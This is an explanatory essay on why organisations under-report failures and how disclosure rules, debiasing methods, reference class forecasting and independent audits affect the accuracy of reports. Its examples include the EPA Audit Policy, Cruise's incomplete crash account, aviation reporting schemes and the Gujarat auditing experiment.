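If all five companies say nothing, the insurer assumes each had the average number of leaks, which is 20. The companies with 0 and 10 leaks can then save money by showing their logs. The three silent companies now average 30, so the company with 20 leaks shows its log too. The last two average 35, so the company with 30 leaks does the same. Only the company with 40 leaks has nothing to gain by showing its log, and the insurer can infer its number from its silence.

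The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this *unravelling* argument in 1981. If the argument held for incidents, regulators would hardly need to require reports. But it assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that outsiders can check it, and that they know every company has something to disclose.

In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed what happens without the last assumption. Add five companies that have no leak sensors and therefore no log, but also average 20 leaks. The insurer can't tell a company with no log from one that is hiding its log. The companies with 0, 10 and 20 leaks still show theirs. The silent group now consists of the five without logs and the two with 30 and 40 leaks, and its average is

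(5 × 20 + 30 + 40) / 7 ≈ 24

The company with 30 leaks would pay more if it showed its log, so the unravelling stops there. The two worst companies with logs pay as if they had 24 leaks. Incident reporting usually resembles this second example, because a hospital that reports no harm may have caused none, or may have missed it or kept quiet about it.

Unravelling can also fail when outsiders know that someone is withholding information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which one player could disclose private information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected the other player to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough when the other player disclosed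 nothing. Readers of incident reports seldom get such feedback, because they don't find out about the incidents an organisation successfully hides.

### The reporting decision

Even if outsiders think nothing of its silence, a company may report a failure because it fears discovery. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which people weigh a penalty against the chance of having to pay it. A simple decision rule follows from their approach. A company should report if

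*R* < *q* × *C*

where *R* is the cost of reporting, including any penalty and damage to its reputation, *q* is the chance of discovery if it stays silent, and *C* is the cost of being found out.

Suppose reporting a leak would cost the ammonia company $3 million and being caught hiding it would cost $20 million. If the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, hiding the leak costs $2 million on average, which is cheaper than reporting it. Reporting becomes cheaper once the chance exceeds 15 per cent.

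A regulator can encourage reporting while leaving the company almost as much reason as before to prevent leaks. If it sets the penalty for a reported leak just below *q* × *C*, the company expects to pay only slightly less by reporting than by staying silent. According to Kaplow and Shavell, this saves the regulator the money it would have spent catching those who report, and spares them the risk of an uncertain penalty.

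The rule assumes that the company knows *q*, but a manager has to estimate it, and she may have a reason to want a low estimate. If the true chance is 20 per cent and she persuades herself that it is 10, she will stay silent and think that prudent. The rule also treats the company as one person, but a site manager may take the blame for a report today, while the consequences of later discovery fall on her successor. Nobody makes the calculation if staff don't recognise an event as reportable, as apparently happened often in the hospitals.

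### Lower penalties for polluters

An organisation that reports its own failures can expose itself to fines. The brewer Coors audited its plant in Golden, Colorado, at some cost, and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) report in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that Colorado then used the company's own disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines, and say the state would never have known about the emissions otherwise.

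Complaints about such cases led several states to protect companies that audited themselves. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a more cautious Audit Policy, which reduces the fines of companies that promptly disclose and correct their own violations. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing can avoid the entire part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence. If it finds the violation some other way, that part falls by 75 per cent. The EPA can still make the company give up any money it saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm.

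In the ammonia example, suppose $1 million of the $3 million cost of reporting is money the company saved by not replacing a valve, and the other $2 million is a fine for the seriousness of the leak. If the regulator waives the fine, reporting costs $1 million, and the company breaks even at a 5 per cent chance of discovery instead of 15.

Toffel and Short (2008) report in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Most of these violations seem to have been minor. Pfaff and colleagues found that 91.5 per cent of violations reported under the policy concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17.0 per cent of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Of the 600 violations described in a 1998 EPA newsletter, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify the authorities about batteries containing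 sulphuric acid. Such failures can matter, because fire crews need to know where the acid is. But the self-reported violations also looked less serious when Pfaff and colleagues compared the fines before any reduction.

The policy excludes serious harm, which probably explains part of the difference. Companies also have to correct what they disclose, and filing a missing form costs much less than installing pollution controls. But the comparison doesn't show how many illegal emissions companies found and did not report. Inspectors choose where to look, so the violations found through ordinary enforcement aren't a representative sample either.

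Evidence is mixed on whether companies disclose because they fear being caught. In related work, Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to disclose after recent enforcement activity, as the decision rule predicts. Earlier research on the same policy found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions increased its use.

Toffel and Short also found that, on average, plants that disclosed violations went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic chemicals, such as tank ruptures and spills, and that regulators inspected them less often. However, the evidence was strong only for plants with clean past records, and there was no such improvement among plants with poor ones. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), concluded more broadly that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their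 compliance and their environmental performance, which suggested that they deserved the lighter scrutiny.

These plants chose to disclose, so a new manager who took pollution seriously could have caused both the disclosure and the improvement. The 2008 figures on releases also came from a government inventory that plants fill in themselves. A plant that audits itself more carefully should find and report more releases, which would partly hide any real improvement. But a plant that expects fewer inspections may find it easier to leave releases out.

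Lighter scrutiny could also discourage the next report. If inspectors reward the ammonia company's disclosure by visiting less often, and the company's chance of being caught falls from 20 per cent to 10, staying silent becomes cheaper than reporting. Short's research on hundreds of industrial facilities found that watching companies that had promised to police themselves worked better than warning them, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Companies also could not rely on getting the reward. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag".

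### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise could not have kept the crash secret, so it had to choose between a full account and a partial one. Its staff met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and did not mention the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the department the full video, but the department said the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of written reports to the federal road safety regulator.

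On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal regulator, $112,500 to California's utilities commission, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. These fines were small for a company of its size, and losing the permits probably hurt it far more. But the department had also judged the cars unsafe, so Cruise might have lost the permits even if it had disclosed everything.

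A company can also give a partial account, which adds a third option to the decision rule. Suppose a full account costs the company $3 million, while a partial one costs $1 million, plus another $20 million if the missing part comes out. The partial account is cheaper on average only if the chance of the missing part coming out is below 10 per cent. At Cruise, it was close to certain to come out. The taxi had filmed the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the meeting with the department, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate.

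Deliberately leaving out the dragging would therefore have been a very bad risk to take. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an adversarial attitude to regulators and a preoccupation with correcting news reports that Cruise had caused the first collision. It did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive regulators. Its explanation is plausible, because people who badly want to show that another driver caused a crash have a reason to dwell on its first few seconds. But Cruise had chosen and paid the law firm, and Cruise later admitted to a false report.

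### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the scheme, now the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to NASA. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) call it the gold standard for voluntary systems run by a body that does not regulate the industry. They point out that a regulator may also avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad.

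The scheme makes reporting less risky in two ways. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA does not fine pilots or suspend their licences for a violation that they report to NASA within ten days. The FAA's protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has not committed another in the previous five years. It doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

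Filing a report therefore works like insurance. A pilot gains most by reporting a mistake that somebody else has probably noticed, such as flying at the wrong altitude under radar coverage. If nobody else could have noticed, she gains little beyond the chance to help other pilots. Many pilots evidently want to help, but the incentive is still strongest for reporting mistakes that the authorities could have found anyway.

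The large number of reports shows that people are willing to use the scheme, but it doesn't show what share of incidents they report. Toffel and Short note that government auditors found in 2004 that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to measure the scheme's effectiveness. The scheme is also an imperfect model for companies, because most of those who report to it are individuals protecting their licences.

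### What a legal duty adds

European aviation law has combined mandatory and voluntary reporting since 2015. Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and others must report certain serious occurrences within 72 hours, and their organisations have another 72 hours to inform the authorities. Staff can report other safety concerns voluntarily. In both cases, employers generally may not punish staff for what they report, and governments generally may not prosecute inadvertent violations that they learn about only from a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

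In the decision rule, a duty to report raises *C*, the cost of being found out, because a company that stays silent has broken another law. But it does not raise the chance of discovery. If that chance is 10 per cent and reporting costs $3 million, reporting is cheaper only if being found out costs more than $30 million. If nobody is looking, the chance is zero and no penalty would make reporting cheaper. Even with a duty to report, American hospitals failed to report most of the reportable harm in their own records.

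A duty to report whatever a company finds can also discourage it from looking. Pfaff and colleagues give the example of a company that would rather not know whether the equipment cleaning its smoke is faulty. Looking can also be expensive. Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four plants in Texas. In the ten-company example above, installing sensors can lower a company's premium but not raise it, as long as the company is free to hide a bad count. If it must reveal the count, its premium is as likely to rise as to fall, and it still has to pay for the sensors. A regulator that makes reporting compulsory may therefore have to make monitoring compulsory too.

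Few governments require incident reports on general-purpose AI, such as chatbots that can do many different tasks. As of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted such a requirement, according to Wei and Heim. The EU also has a separate reporting duty for systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. That duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026). However, the EU has postponed the main requirements for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

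### Protecting reporters or informing the public

Confidentiality makes people more willing to report, but it also withholds information that others could use. Passengers cannot use NASA's anonymous accounts to choose an airline, for example, although pilots who read them can avoid the same mistakes. Confidentiality also prevents unravelling, because outsiders who don't know which companies have reported cannot think worse of those that haven't.

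Wei and Heim argue that learning from incidents and holding companies accountable for them often require reporting systems with opposite designs, and that few systems attempt both. They suggest governments may need several systems, each with a single goal. The choice depends partly on who has to act on the information. If 50 sites use the same faulty valve, their engineers need to know about the valve but not which site it failed at, while people living near that site need to know the failure happened there.

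One reasonable compromise is to protect people who report near misses and honest mistakes, while requiring public, named reports of serious harm. The American and European aviation rules both partly do this by withholding protection from the worst conduct. But any such boundary gives people a new incentive to misclassify incidents. A company could describe an injury as a near miss, much as the Dallas–Fort Worth facility filed errors as "non-events".

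Removing names also protects reporters less when there are few of them. An anonymous report of a near miss in the air could come from any of thousands of flights. But only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, so a reader who knows the field may be able to identify the company from the technical details alone.

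## Can people with a stake correct their own estimates?

A lighter penalty may persuade a company to report a leak it knows about, but it can't correct a risk estimate the company sincerely gets wrong. To correct such errors, psychologists and planners have developed procedures, known collectively as *debiasing*, that people can apply to their own judgement.

The simplest correction is to tell people about the bias and ask them to be fair, which the psychologist Hal Arkes called "absolutely worthless" in 1981. Babcock and colleagues tried this with participants in their motorcycle lawsuit experiment. Those who learned about the bias expected the other side to show it but seemed to think they were immune. Their predictions stayed as biased as before, and they settled no more often.

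### Considering the opposite

A more promising method is to make people write down reasons why they might be wrong. In 1984 Charles Lord and two colleagues tested a version of this on people with strong views about capital punishment, who usually judge a study more harshly when they dislike its result. Telling them to be fair and impartial made no difference, but the bias disappeared when they had to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

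The ammonia engineer could ask that question about the 12 leaks she set aside. Would she also have left out a site with old valves or a careless contractor if it had not leaked? To be consistent, she would have to remove every site without a leak that had the same features. If 108 of the 180 sites without leaks had those features, she would be left with 8 leaks at 80 sites, and her estimate would return to 10 per cent.

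Babcock and colleagues tried the method on 49 pairs of business students. After reading the case file, participants in 23 of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case. They then predicted the judge's award and negotiated as usual.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Legal costs in the game | $27,308 | $13,478 |

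The remaining gap of $4,676 could be due to chance, but with so few pairs the true gap could also be above $15,000. The result fits Kunda's account of a one-sided search, because the list makes people look for evidence they would otherwise skip.

Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, point out that the "judge's award" was one expert's valuation of the case, so the experiment is better evidence that the two sides came to agree than that they became accurate. They add that the instructions also told participants that plaintiffs' figures typically ran $20,000 above defendants'. Some participants may simply have adjusted their predictions for that gap, although the earlier failure of warnings makes this less likely.

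Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 law students, after cutting a sentence they thought too suggestive. Without the list, students representing the plaintiff predicted awards $8,172 higher than those representing the defendant. With the list, the plaintiff's side predicted awards $3,065 lower than the defendant's, a gap not statistically distinguishable from zero. On a rough calculation, however, the difference between the two gaps was only borderline significant.

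The students also said what they would consider a *fair* settlement. The list hardly narrowed the gap in their answers, which was $16,351 without it and $15,684 with it. A safety engineer faces a similar pair of questions when she estimates how likely a leak is and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Listing her reasons for doubt might improve her estimate but leave her decision as biased as before.

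The method has done worse with professionals. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers to name a minimum goal for a case going to trial and estimate their chance of achieving it. Lawyers who were 86 to 100 per cent confident succeeded only 70 per cent of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) reports that neither thinking of reasons they might fail nor years of experience made lawyers more accurate.

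The researchers suggested that lawyers resist correction because they have more invested in real cases. The list may also have told them nothing new. A student who has just read 27 pages may not have thought about the weaknesses, but a lawyer who has spent months on a case has probably prepared an answer to each. The two kinds of study also measure different things, because the lawyers chose their own goals and had no opponent making a matching prediction. Even so, an engineer who has worked at a plant for ten years resembles the lawyers more than the students, so the lawyers' result is probably the better guide to how much making a list would help her.

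### The bias blind spot

People are also unlikely to use a correction they don't think they need. In 2002 Emily Pronin and two colleagues named the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. Their participants thought they were less prone to a range of biases than the average person. Many also rated themselves better than average on various qualities and insisted that these ratings were objective, even after reading how such ratings can be biased.

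Pronin's explanation is that people use different evidence for themselves and for others. They judge other people's bias by what those people do and stand to gain. They judge their own by looking inward for a wish to distort the answer, which they don't find even when their search for evidence was motivated. The forensic experts who suspected everyone but people like themselves fit this explanation, and so do the company-sale agents who admitted to some bias but greatly underestimated it. Intelligence doesn't seem to help. In 2012 Richard West and two colleagues found that people who did better on tests of cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as other people's.

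Training might shrink the blind spot. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that computer games with personal feedback reduced six biases, including this one, by more than 30 per cent immediately and by more than 20 per cent up to three months later. But no player's job or premium depended on their answers, and the practising lawyers' results are a reason to doubt that the improvement would last among people with a real stake.

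An organisation that wants its staff to consider the opposite should require it for every estimate. Estimators who can choose will skip the exercise when they feel sure they are objective, and that feeling is not evidence that they are.

### Answering to an audience

Another way to make people think harder is to have them justify their estimate. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that such *accountability* helps only under particular conditions. People are most likely to examine their own reasoning if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in the reasoning than in the answer.

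Other kinds of accountability can make the estimate worse. If people know what the audience thinks, they tend to shift their own views towards it. If they have already taken a position, they put their effort into defending it. Tetlock and two colleagues saw both reactions in a 1989 experiment on controversial social issues. People who had already stated a position mostly produced arguments for it, while those who had not, and who faced an audience with unknown views, thought about the issues in a more complex way.

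So it matters whom the ammonia engineer answers to, and when. If she presents her estimate to a plant manager who needs it to stay below 5 per cent, she knows which answer will please him. Having a safety committee read her finished report instead may not reduce the bias much, because by then she has a number to defend. But if the committee tells her at the start that it will ask how she chose her comparison sites and why she excluded any, she has a reason to look for objections while she can still change her mind.

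Many companies hold people accountable for outcomes rather than reasoning, which works poorly for rare events. An engineer who estimates the risk of a leak over ten years at 4 per cent, when it is actually 10 per cent, will probably see no leak in that time, and her managers may then praise her for the estimate.

### Disclosing the conflict

A party with a stake can also leave its estimate unchanged and disclose the stake, so that readers can adjust for it themselves. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure requires little effort and lets the conflicted party carry on much as before.

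*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. In the experiment, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had better information. The guessers earned more for accuracy, but some of the advisers earned more if the guess was high. Those advisers exaggerated, and they exaggerated much more when the guessers knew how the advisers were paid. The guessers expected some exaggeration but allowed for too little of it, so disclosure left them worse off.

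In an invented example, a jar holds $18. An adviser with a hidden conflict says $20, and the guesser believes him. Once the conflict is public, the adviser says $25. The guesser takes off $3 for bias and arrives at $22, which is twice as far from the truth as the first guess.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two explanations for why advisers exaggerate more after a warning about their bias. They may expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel that the warning gives them moral permission, since anyone who takes the advice now does so knowingly. In either case, the extra bias is probably shading rather than sincere belief, because the adviser is reacting to what the listener knows and has learned nothing new about the coins.

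The advisers in that experiment risked nothing by exaggerating, and the guessers had no alternative to their advice. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, changed both conditions. They paired 202 students as advisers and investors. Each adviser knew that an asset's value lay between 26 and 50, so an honest estimate was 38. But advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high. Investors could refuse to invest, and the adviser then lost the bonus. Some investors could also pay to have the adviser fined if the advice proved bad.

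| | Adviser's average distance from 38 | Investor's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict hidden, no fines | 20 | 22 |
| Conflict hidden, fines possible | 20 | 23 |
| Conflict disclosed, no fines | 15 | 22 |
| Conflict disclosed, fines possible | 10 | 14 |

Disclosure alone did no harm here, but it did not significantly reduce the bias. Disclosure combined with fines roughly halved it. But advisers seem to have feared the fines more than they should have. An adviser who raised the investor's estimate by 25 points gained 10 points in pay. The fine was 25 points, but only 15 per cent of investors who knew about the conflict chose to use it, so exaggerating cost less than 4 points in fines on average. Advisers who played repeatedly might have worked this out. The rules also guaranteed a fine if the investor had asked for one and lost money on bad advice. Nobody could impose such a fine in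 time to matter for a risk that may not become apparent for decades.

Advisers who want repeat business have another reason to be honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) had advisers value two jars of coins over many rounds. Clients gave the advisers star ratings and used these to choose whom to consult. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client who picked her and another 50 cents if the client then chose jar A. When the bonus was secret, advisers valued the same jar about equally with or without it, but when clients knew about the bonus, advisers valued a jar 52 cents higher if it carried one.

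That is only about 3 per cent of an average jar's value, and the evidence for it is weak. Each condition had 18 advisers, and the result is borderline significant (*p* = 0.099) once the analysis allows for repeated answers from the same people. More surprisingly, clients who knew about the bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the jar that paid the adviser, given the same valuations. Deck and Tracy suggest that some clients wanted to help the adviser earn more. Other experiments have found that disclosure can make people feel pressure to follow advice they trust less.

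In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A doctor who sincerely prefers a sponsor's drug gives the patient no such signal. Disclosure is still useful if readers can go elsewhere or punish bad advice. But it can't make a sincere estimate more accurate, because declaring a conflict doesn't change what the estimator believes.

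### Reference class forecasting

The methods above leave the estimate to the interested party's judgement. *Reference class forecasting* replaces much of that judgement with the record of similar cases. It grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy, and Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm COWI turned it into official guidance for British transport projects in 2004. It has three steps.

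1. Choose a class of finished projects similar to the planned one.
2. Find out how far each one's final cost was above or below its estimate, and put the results in order.
3. Adjust the new estimate by the overrun at the chosen point in that distribution.

Suppose the ammonia company's engineers estimate that new tanks will cost $10 million. The company finds ten similar projects, whose final costs differed from their estimates by −5, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 100 per cent. The median was 25 per cent, so a budget of $12.5 million has about an even chance of being enough. Eight of the ten projects cost at most 50 per cent more than estimated, so the company needs $15 million for about an 80 per cent chance. The past overruns include the effects of carelessness, hope and dishonesty, so nobody has to decide which of these influenced the engineers.

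In Flyvbjerg's study of 258 transport projects, final costs exceeded estimates by an average of 45 per cent for rail, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than forecast, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, attacked this work in 2018. Flyvbjerg measured overruns from the decision to build, when the design may be far from finished. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that much of the later increase comes from changes to the project and better information about it, and that neither is evidence of delusion or lying. The size of an overrun depends heavily on the starting point. If a government approves a road at $10 million, signs a contract for $12 million and finally pays $13 million, the overrun is 30 per cent from the decision to build but about 8 per cent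 from the contract.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that the decision to build is the right starting point for judging whether decision-makers had good information. They also said planners should expect projects to change, so failing to allow for this is a form of optimism. They have the better argument about the starting point, since a minister can't withdraw approval for a road when the contract price arrives. But Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui are right that one can't infer from an overrun alone what the forecaster believed. The method can work whoever is right, as long as past overruns are measured from the same stage at which the new estimate is made.

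The new guidance was first applied in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for a tram line in Edinburgh. The budget was £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. The firm calculated that £357 million would give an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million an 80 per cent chance. It warned that even these figures were probably too low, because the guidance was meant for projects at the point of the decision to build and this one was at an earlier stage. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices. The route had changed by then, so the comparison is rough, but the correction was in the right direction but much too small.

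One project can't show how well the method works in general. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it with standard forecasting techniques on data from real projects, and the method gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and time. This supports the method's arithmetic, but the researchers who applied it had no stake in the projects.

It is harder to tell whether the method reduces overruns in practice. Britain and Denmark have made it compulsory for large public projects, but a fall in overruns afterwards wouldn't show that projects cost less, because raising budgets also reduces overruns. A project that costs $13 million is 30 per cent over a $10 million budget but exactly on budget if it was given $13 million. Bigger budgets may even encourage managers to spend more. A better test is whether about half of projects finish within budgets meant to give them an even chance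 of doing so. If far more than half do, either the forecasts have become too pessimistic or managers have become better at controlling costs.

### Choosing the class

An interested party can still skew the result at the first step. Suppose the ammonia company's project manager removes the two worst projects from his list because their contractors went bankrupt. The middle overrun drops from 25 to 15 per cent, and the even-chance budget drops from $12.5 million to $11.5 million. Like the engineer with her 12 leaks, he has not checked whether the projects with smaller overruns also had contractors go bankrupt.

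Planners can honestly disagree about which reference class a project belongs to. A tram runs on rails but along streets, so its planners could defend comparing it with either rail or road projects. Flyvbjerg's average overruns would raise a £100 million estimate to £145 million using rail projects and £120 million using road projects. Forecasters call the resulting argument "reference class tennis", and a planner who needs the project approved will find the case for roads more convincing.

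A manager who knows the adjustment in advance can also cancel it out. If he expects the finance department to add 25 per cent and wants a budget of $10 million, he can submit an estimate of $8 million. Past overruns are then no longer a guide to how much to add, because the earlier estimates came from people who had no such reason to start low.

The ammonia engineer had a reference class of 200 sites from the start, and she still arrived at 4 per cent. Her company could have made that figure harder to reach by fixing the class and the rules for excluding sites before anyone saw which sites had leaked, and by applying those rules equally to sites that had leaked and sites that had not. It could also have required her to report the result for every plausible class. But an experienced engineer often knows which kinds of site rarely leak without looking at the records, so she could still write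 rules that favoured them.

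## When does an independent reviewer correct a biased report?

The ammonia company could pay an outsider to check its engineer's work instead of relying on her rules. Outside auditors are common in accounting, food safety and pollution control, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays them, which gives them a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best test of a different arrangement, a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

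### The ordinary system in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit, because government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent its results to the plant and the regulator.

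The scheme's rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

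To find out what the auditors should have reported, the researchers hired engineering colleges to back-check the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places in the plants soon after the auditors' visits. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the results under the ordinary system were:

| Reading | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the legal limit | 20% | 22% |
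| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Auditors put nearly three-quarters of the plants just inside the limit. The back-checks showed no such cluster, though they would have if the plants had been spending just enough on pollution control to comply. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

### What the experiment changed

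The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
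3. The engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

By the end of the second year, auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, from 29 per cent to about 5. But for soot and dust, auditors still put 39 per cent of readings just inside the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

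Of the 34 audit firms in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants in the new system. This suggests that the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors, and that most of the false readings were strategic misreporting. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking one has no sincere belief to correct, unlike the agents in the company-sale experiment. The Gujarat results are therefore much better evidence that review can stop people from altering or inventing figures than that it can correct a motivated belief.

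Plants in the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

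### Which change did the work?

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, but they do have some evidence on two of them.

When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after falling for a year. This timing is consistent with the pay causing the jump, but something else could have changed at the same time. At the end of the study, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system, where auditors did not expect it. Audit firms that had just had a client back-checked then reported more accurately at old-system plants. The researchers call this evidence on back-checks tentative.

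The changes probably also depended on one another. If only the fee had risen, auditors would have been paid more for the same invented readings. With back-checks alone, plants could still have hired auditors with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had still been too low to cover the measurements.

Checking one visit in five is a stronger deterrent than it sounds, at least for auditors with several clients. It deters a reviewer hired for a single job much less. Suppose each visit has an independent 20 per cent chance of a back-check. An auditor who invents the readings for all three visits to one plant has a 51 per cent chance of escaping a check (0.8³). If she does the same at five plants, her chance falls to about 3.5 per cent (0.8¹⁵).

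### When customers choose their inspector

Car owners in New York State can choose which private garage tests their car's emissions, and the state sets the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each additional competitor turned slightly over 1 per cent of failures into passes.

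Garages had a reason to be lenient. Owners were 11 per cent less likely to return the following year to a garage that had failed their car, and could also take their repair business elsewhere.

Areas with many competing garages differ from areas with few in other ways that might affect pass rates. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked separately at 442 garages that seemed to test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. These garages had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of competitors nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on results for cars built from 2001 onwards, which are harder to pass fraudulently because the test rules are stricter. Both results suggest that the higher pass rates in competitive areas come from leniency rather than from general differences between neighbourhoods.

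The effect of one extra competitor is small, but it is only part of the effect of letting customers choose, because even a garage with no close neighbour can lose a customer to one further away. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies of an older type of test, which estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found a sudden drop in the number of emissions results at the legal limit, similar to the one in Gujarat. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

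New York audited every garage at least once in 2010, some of them undercover, and revoked 66 licences. Leniency evidently persisted despite these audits, under a system that still let customers choose their inspector.

### Who pays the reviewer?

Who pays the reviewer matters too, but perhaps less than selection. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by the same auditing company. They compared each factory with itself over time. Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer of its goods paid (about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5).

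This difference is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. One plausible reason is that buyers nearly always decided which factories the auditors would visit and who would pay. A factory that has to pay for an audit but can't choose a lenient auditor has little power over the result. Short and colleagues also had no back-checks, so they can't rule out that factories were in better condition when they paid for the audit.

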